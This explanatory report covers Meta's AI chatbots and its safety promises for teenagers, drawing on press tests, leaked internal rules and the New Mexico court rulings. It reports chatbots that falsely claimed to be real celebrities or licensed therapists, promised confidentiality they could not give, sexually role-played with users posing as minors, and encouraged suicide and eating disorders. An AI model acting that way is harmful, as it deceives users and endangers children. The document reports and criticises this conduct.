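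Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but Andy Stone, a company spokesman, told Reuters that the celebrity characters were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parodies. Some had no such label. In several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real actors and singers, and they routinely made sexual advances. A "parody" label on a chatbot that claims to be Taylor Swift has the same weakness as the letters "AI" beneath Big sis Billie's name. Meta also relied on the parody label to allow characters that its rules would otherwise forbid. It deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before Reuters published its story.

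### Marks on images

An image is easier to label than a conversation, because the label can stay with the image, while a chatbot can contradict its label by claiming to be human. In February 2024 Meta announced that it would also label images from other companies' AI tools on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it could detect standard signals in the file. It began adding "Made with AI" labels that May. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into a menu if an image had only been edited with AI, which made the label less misleading on real photographs but easier to miss.

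Even if these marks worked perfectly, they would only tell viewers that a picture was fake and would not address harm from its content. The celebrity chatbots produced photorealistic pictures of adult stars in lingerie and a shirtless picture of a 16-year-old actor at the beach. Stone said that Meta's tools should not have created intimate images of the adults or any pictures of child celebrities.

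### What Meta did with the conversations

The therapist chatbot that gave 404 Media a false licence number also told the reporter that everything they said was "completely confidential". 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports that a Meta spokesperson would not answer when the publication asked whether such conversations were confidential.

Meta's own promises in 2023 had been much narrower. It said that it did not train its AIs on private messages with friends and family, but it might use messages to the chatbots to improve them. A user who mentioned loving beach holidays might get suggestions for beaches in a later chat. Users could delete an AI's copy of their messages by typing a command. Meta had also told Markey that it might one day use conversations with the chatbots to personalise ads.

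Two years later, in October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. By then more than a billion people used Meta AI every month. Nusca (2025) reported in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users could adjust their ad preferences but could not opt out of this use of their chats, although Meta would automatically exclude some conversations. Naidu (2025) reported in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that the change took effect on the announced date under Instagram's new privacy policy.

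This broke no promise, because Martin had expressly kept the option open, and Meta began notifying users on 7 October. His statement that Meta had no specific plans for ads inside the chatbots' answers has also held up. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, December 2026) contrasted Meta, which uses chats to target ads on Facebook and Instagram, with companies that place ads in the chat itself. Markey had asked Meta not to target young users with this data, and Martin had not committed to that. A Japanese government working group found in 2026 that Meta was using the chats of people aged 18 and over, according to 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用* (2026).

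The change does give Meta a stronger reason to want long, personal conversations. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it probably adds to the company's financial incentive to keep people chatting, which she called "one of the vectors for harm". A character that passes for a friend would serve that goal better than one that keeps reminding people it is software.

In June 2026 Meta also announced that it would personalise its chatbot's answers using people's activity on other companies' apps and websites, which it already used for ads. Users can turn off the personalisation, but Meta will still collect the data (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites to*).

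## Did the safeguards protect teenagers?

Meta opened its chatbots to everyone aged 13 and over at launch, so its general safety claims covered teenagers too. It also made a few promises specifically about young users.

### What Meta promised

In the September post, Meta wrote that it was teaching its models guidelines that made them less likely to give answers "inappropriate for all ages on our apps". It also said the chatbots would suggest local suicide and eating disorder organisations in reply to certain questions.

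The September report also promised that Meta would notify parents the first time their supervised teenager used its generative AI tools on Messenger, and let them see which AIs the teenager chatted with. This applied only to families who had set up Meta's optional parental supervision tools. In its letter to Senator Markey that October, Meta (2023) said it was routinely testing and retraining its models so that the features suited "everyone 13 and older". It also accepted that it needed to work out how teenagers might misuse the features so that it could build countermeasures.

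Meta's promise of "less likely" is about a rate, but Meta published no rate, so one bad conversation can't refute it. Its promise of referrals is easier to check, because a tester can bring up suicide and see whether the chatbot offers help.

### Objections inside the company

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, less than eight weeks after the launch, The Information reported. Most of its members moved to the generative AI product group. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. That may be true, and specialists can have more influence when they work alongside the people building a product, but they would also answer to managers whose job was to ship it.

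Meta's safety staff raised concerns in the following months, according to emails and messages that New Mexico obtained for its lawsuit against the company. These became public in January 2026, and Reuters described them. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were under 18. Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed, because such characters sexualise minors. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that, as Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* also reports.

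In a March 2024 exchange, one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a parental control to turn generative AI off, but that the product's leaders had refused, calling it Zuckerberg's decision. The same exchange mentions work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be able to use. But according to a message from February, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance.

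These messages are colleagues' accounts of Zuckerberg's views. He wrote none of them, and the state chose which ones to file. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking. The objections from Sinha, Davis and Clegg are firmer evidence because all three were stating their own views. Senior staff had clearly warned Meta about romantic companions before it opened AI Studio to the wider public in July 2024.

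Meta broke no promise by refusing parents an off switch, because in 2023 it had offered them only a notice and a list. But without one, parents who got the notice and objected had no setting they could change.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal published *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children*. Over several months, its reporters had held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and with user-made characters. They varied the scenario and the age they gave, sometimes posing as young teenagers.

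Both Meta AI and the user-made characters took part in sexual role-play with users who had said they were minors, and sometimes escalated it. Meta AI did so even in celebrity voices that Meta had paid to use. Some of the user-made characters were supposed to be children. In some conversations, the chatbot continued even after stating that the behaviour it was acting out was illegal, so it had evidently picked up the relevant facts about age.

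The Journal also attributed the weak limits to Meta's reaction to the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where its model had been harder to provoke than its rivals, but also duller. According to people familiar with the episode, product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg thought the team was being too cautious, and Meta made an exception for romantic role-play in its ban on explicit content. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. If the sources are right, Meta deliberately gave up some of the caution it was advertising in September 2023.

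Meta called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies that Meta AI and AI Studio characters sent to under-18s over 30 days. Meta also blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply restricted explicit conversations in the celebrity voices.

The objection has some merit. Reporters who steer a chatbot towards sex can show that it will give sexual replies, but not how often teenagers receive them. Meta's estimate of 0.02%, or one reply in 5,000, is the only public figure on frequency. That could still be a lot of replies. If a million teenagers each received 100 replies in a month (invented numbers), 20,000 of those replies would be sexual. The estimate also averages over all replies, including help with homework, so the rate could be far higher among teenagers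 who chatted with companion characters.

Calling the conversations "manufactured" is a weaker defence. Red teamers also manufacture conversations, and Meta had cited thousands of hours of red teaming as a reason to trust its chatbots. It had also told Markey that it would study how teenagers might misuse them, and a 14-year-old trying to flirt with a chatbot is a fairly predictable example.

### The rulebook

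Four months later, Horwitz revealed that Meta's own rules had permitted some of this behaviour. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Reuters, August 2025) describes the Content Risk Standards, an internal document of more than 200 pages defining what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

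The rules allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or "sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to demean people based on characteristics such as race, and to make false claims about real people if they included a disclaimer that the claims were untrue. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers.

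Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children. Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibited sexualising children. He conceded that Meta had not enforced its policies consistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned and would not share the revised document. In his 2025 letter, Markey complained that Meta had revised the rules only after Reuters exposed them.

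These passages seem unlikely to have been a mistake, since someone had drawn a line at age 13 and several departments had approved the result. Employees had also been discussing romantic chatbots for under-18s in early 2024, so the idea was familiar inside Meta.

This kind of rulebook affects the model directly. Meta's September report said that people labelled the model's answers as safe or unsafe "in accordance with our policies", and those labels trained the safety reward model. Suppose a chatbot writes a romantic reply to a 15-year-old. A rater who follows the rulebook marks it as safe, the reward model learns to give similar replies a high safety score, and training no longer discourages them.

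The same mistake would also get past Meta's other safeguards, because they all depended on the same definition of "safe". Raters sorted the red team's results by type of policy violation, and those results also helped train the filters. When a user reported a reply, a reviewer checked whether it had broken a policy. If the policy permits romantic replies to children, these checks have no basis for counting one as a failure.

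Nobody outside Meta knows how many ratings relied on these passages or whether the 2023 rules contained them. The rulebook is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of what the Journal found.

### Self-harm and eating disorders

By 2025, 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot from some company at least once, according to a survey cited by Markey and conducted by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families. Common Sense Media also tested the promise about referrals most directly. In August 2025 it published a risk assessment of Meta AI, which the Washington Post described in detail. Over two months, adult testers working with psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm lab had talked to the assistant through accounts registered to teenagers.

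In conversations about suicide and self-harm, Meta AI responded appropriately, for example by giving a crisis line number, only about one time in five. In one conversation it offered to join the user in suicide and later brought the plan up again. It also gave test accounts advice that would support an eating disorder, including a dangerously restrictive diet, and generated images that idealised extreme thinness. It sometimes claimed to be a real person. Common Sense rated the risk as unacceptable and said that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI.

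The organisation campaigns for laws to keep companion chatbots away from minors, so it had a stake in the result. The testers also chose the topics, but that matters less here than it did for sexual role-play, because Meta had promised referrals for exactly these conversations. A teenager who mentions suicide isn't trying to defeat a safeguard. Meta's wording, "in response to certain queries", allows for some misses, but hardly for four in five.

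The test also covered Meta AI itself, so Meta couldn't blame the results on a badly designed user-made character. Meta replied that it does not permit content encouraging suicide or eating disorders and that it was working on the problems. The result shows that the safeguard was unreliable nearly two years after Meta announced it, but not how well the launch version handled such conversations, because the models had changed since 2023. Meta's internal red-team test of an unreleased product in June 2025 supports the same conclusion about the safeguard's unreliability.

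### What Meta changed

In spring 2025, before the rulebook became public, Instagram began blocking minors from AI Studio, 404 Media reported. At the end of August, after Reuters' story and letters from senators and 44 state attorneys general, Meta announced interim rules. It would train its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with them, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations. Teenagers would keep access to only a limited set of characters.

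Stephanie Otway, a Meta spokeswoman, acknowledged to TechCrunch that the chatbots had previously been able to talk to teenagers about all these subjects in ways the company had considered appropriate, and said Meta now regarded that as a mistake. Her account is franker than Stone's because she described the mistake as a decision about the product, rather than as erroneous passages in a document.

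In October, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics their teenagers discussed. This was close to the off switch that employees had reportedly sought in early 2024, except that it didn't cover Meta AI. Fortune (2025) reported that parents could not turn off the assistant and would not see full conversations. By then parents could already see whether their teenagers were chatting with characters, so Meta appears to have kept at least that part of its 2023 promise.

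Mosseri and Wang also set a new standard for replies to teenagers, inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and up. Meta later added a note that it had not worked with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the American rating system, and that the association did not endorse Meta's settings. The comparison gives parents a familiar reference, but a ratings board classifies finished films, and a chatbot's replies can't be classified before it writes them.

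Meta's parental controls for AI characters were due in early 2026, but on 23 January, before releasing them, the company announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. The pause covered users who had given a teenage birthday and those Meta's age-prediction system flagged as likely teenagers. Meta said it was building a better version of the characters, which would have parental controls. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* linked the decision to the earlier reports of sexual conversations with minors. The announcement came ten days before the New Mexico jury trial began, but Meta did not give the trial as a reason.

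Access does not appear to have returned. Meta's announcement still carried no notice of a new version in July 2026, and its later measures for teenagers have dealt with the assistant:

| Date | New measure |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | Parents in five countries can see the topics of a teenager's conversations with Meta AI |
| July 2026 | Meta announces alerts to parents if a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide |
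| October 2026 | The list of topics, covering the past seven days, extends to the separate Meta AI app |

In the April version, parents see broad categories such as health and wellbeing and can open them to find narrower ones such as mental health (The American Bazaar, 2026). The alerts, described in ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026), respond more directly to what Common Sense found. Parents can also choose a stricter "Limited Content" setting for the app, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026).

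The pause is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on a model answering well. But Meta still has to recognise which users are teenagers, and teenagers can still use Meta AI, which did so badly in Common Sense's tests. A parent could learn from a list of topics that a teenager had discussed mental health, but not whether the chatbot had offered a crisis line or encouraged a harmful plan.

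### The New Mexico verdict

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, mainly over the dangers to children on Facebook and Instagram. On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), to calculate the penalty, the jury had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or would not have used it if Meta had. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

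The jurors reached a verdict on the platform as a whole, not on chatbots, though they heard some evidence about chatbots, including testimony from Damon McCoy, the state's expert. Nobody can say what share of the $375 million, if any, reflects what a chatbot wrote.

After a second trial, held without a jury in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. A short section of his ruling covers the chatbots and bears directly on Meta's complaint about manufactured tests. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools. Yet it had "expressed exasperated surprise", he wrote, that they and other users did not use the chatbots as intended. He found that such misuse was foreseeable and reasonably to be expected.

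Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults in the state from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The order is much stricter than Meta's 2023 promise to make bad answers less likely, and training and filters alone can't guarantee compliance.

The order is limited to one state and five years. Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request for a child safety monitor, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. He also wrote that his orders apply to Facebook and Instagram but not WhatsApp, where teenagers can also use Meta AI. Meta said it would appeal and had no deadline for introducing the measures, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year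 period pauses until the appeal ends. A later $25 billion New Mexico judgment concerns privacy and content moderation on Facebook (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### The other states' settlement

A larger case ended that month without a ruling on chatbots. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had begun a test trial in federal court in Oakland, accusing Meta of designing features that harm young users. The case settled in the trial's second week (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, 2026). The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, so the total is often given as about $18 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media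 use*, 2026). Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too weak, Newsday reported.

The judge approved the agreement on 27 August. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day, a block on the apps at night, hidden like counts and stronger age checks, among other measures. None of the measures it lists deals with chatbots. In *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Gioino (2026) that he had hoped for a nationwide version of his state's ban on romantic chatbot interactions with minors. He was already drafting a state law on chatbots and children. On the day of the settlement, Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, called AI chatbots "a comparable concern", according to Whitford and Miller's *AI chatbots offer next front for US state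 AGs following Meta settlement* (2026).
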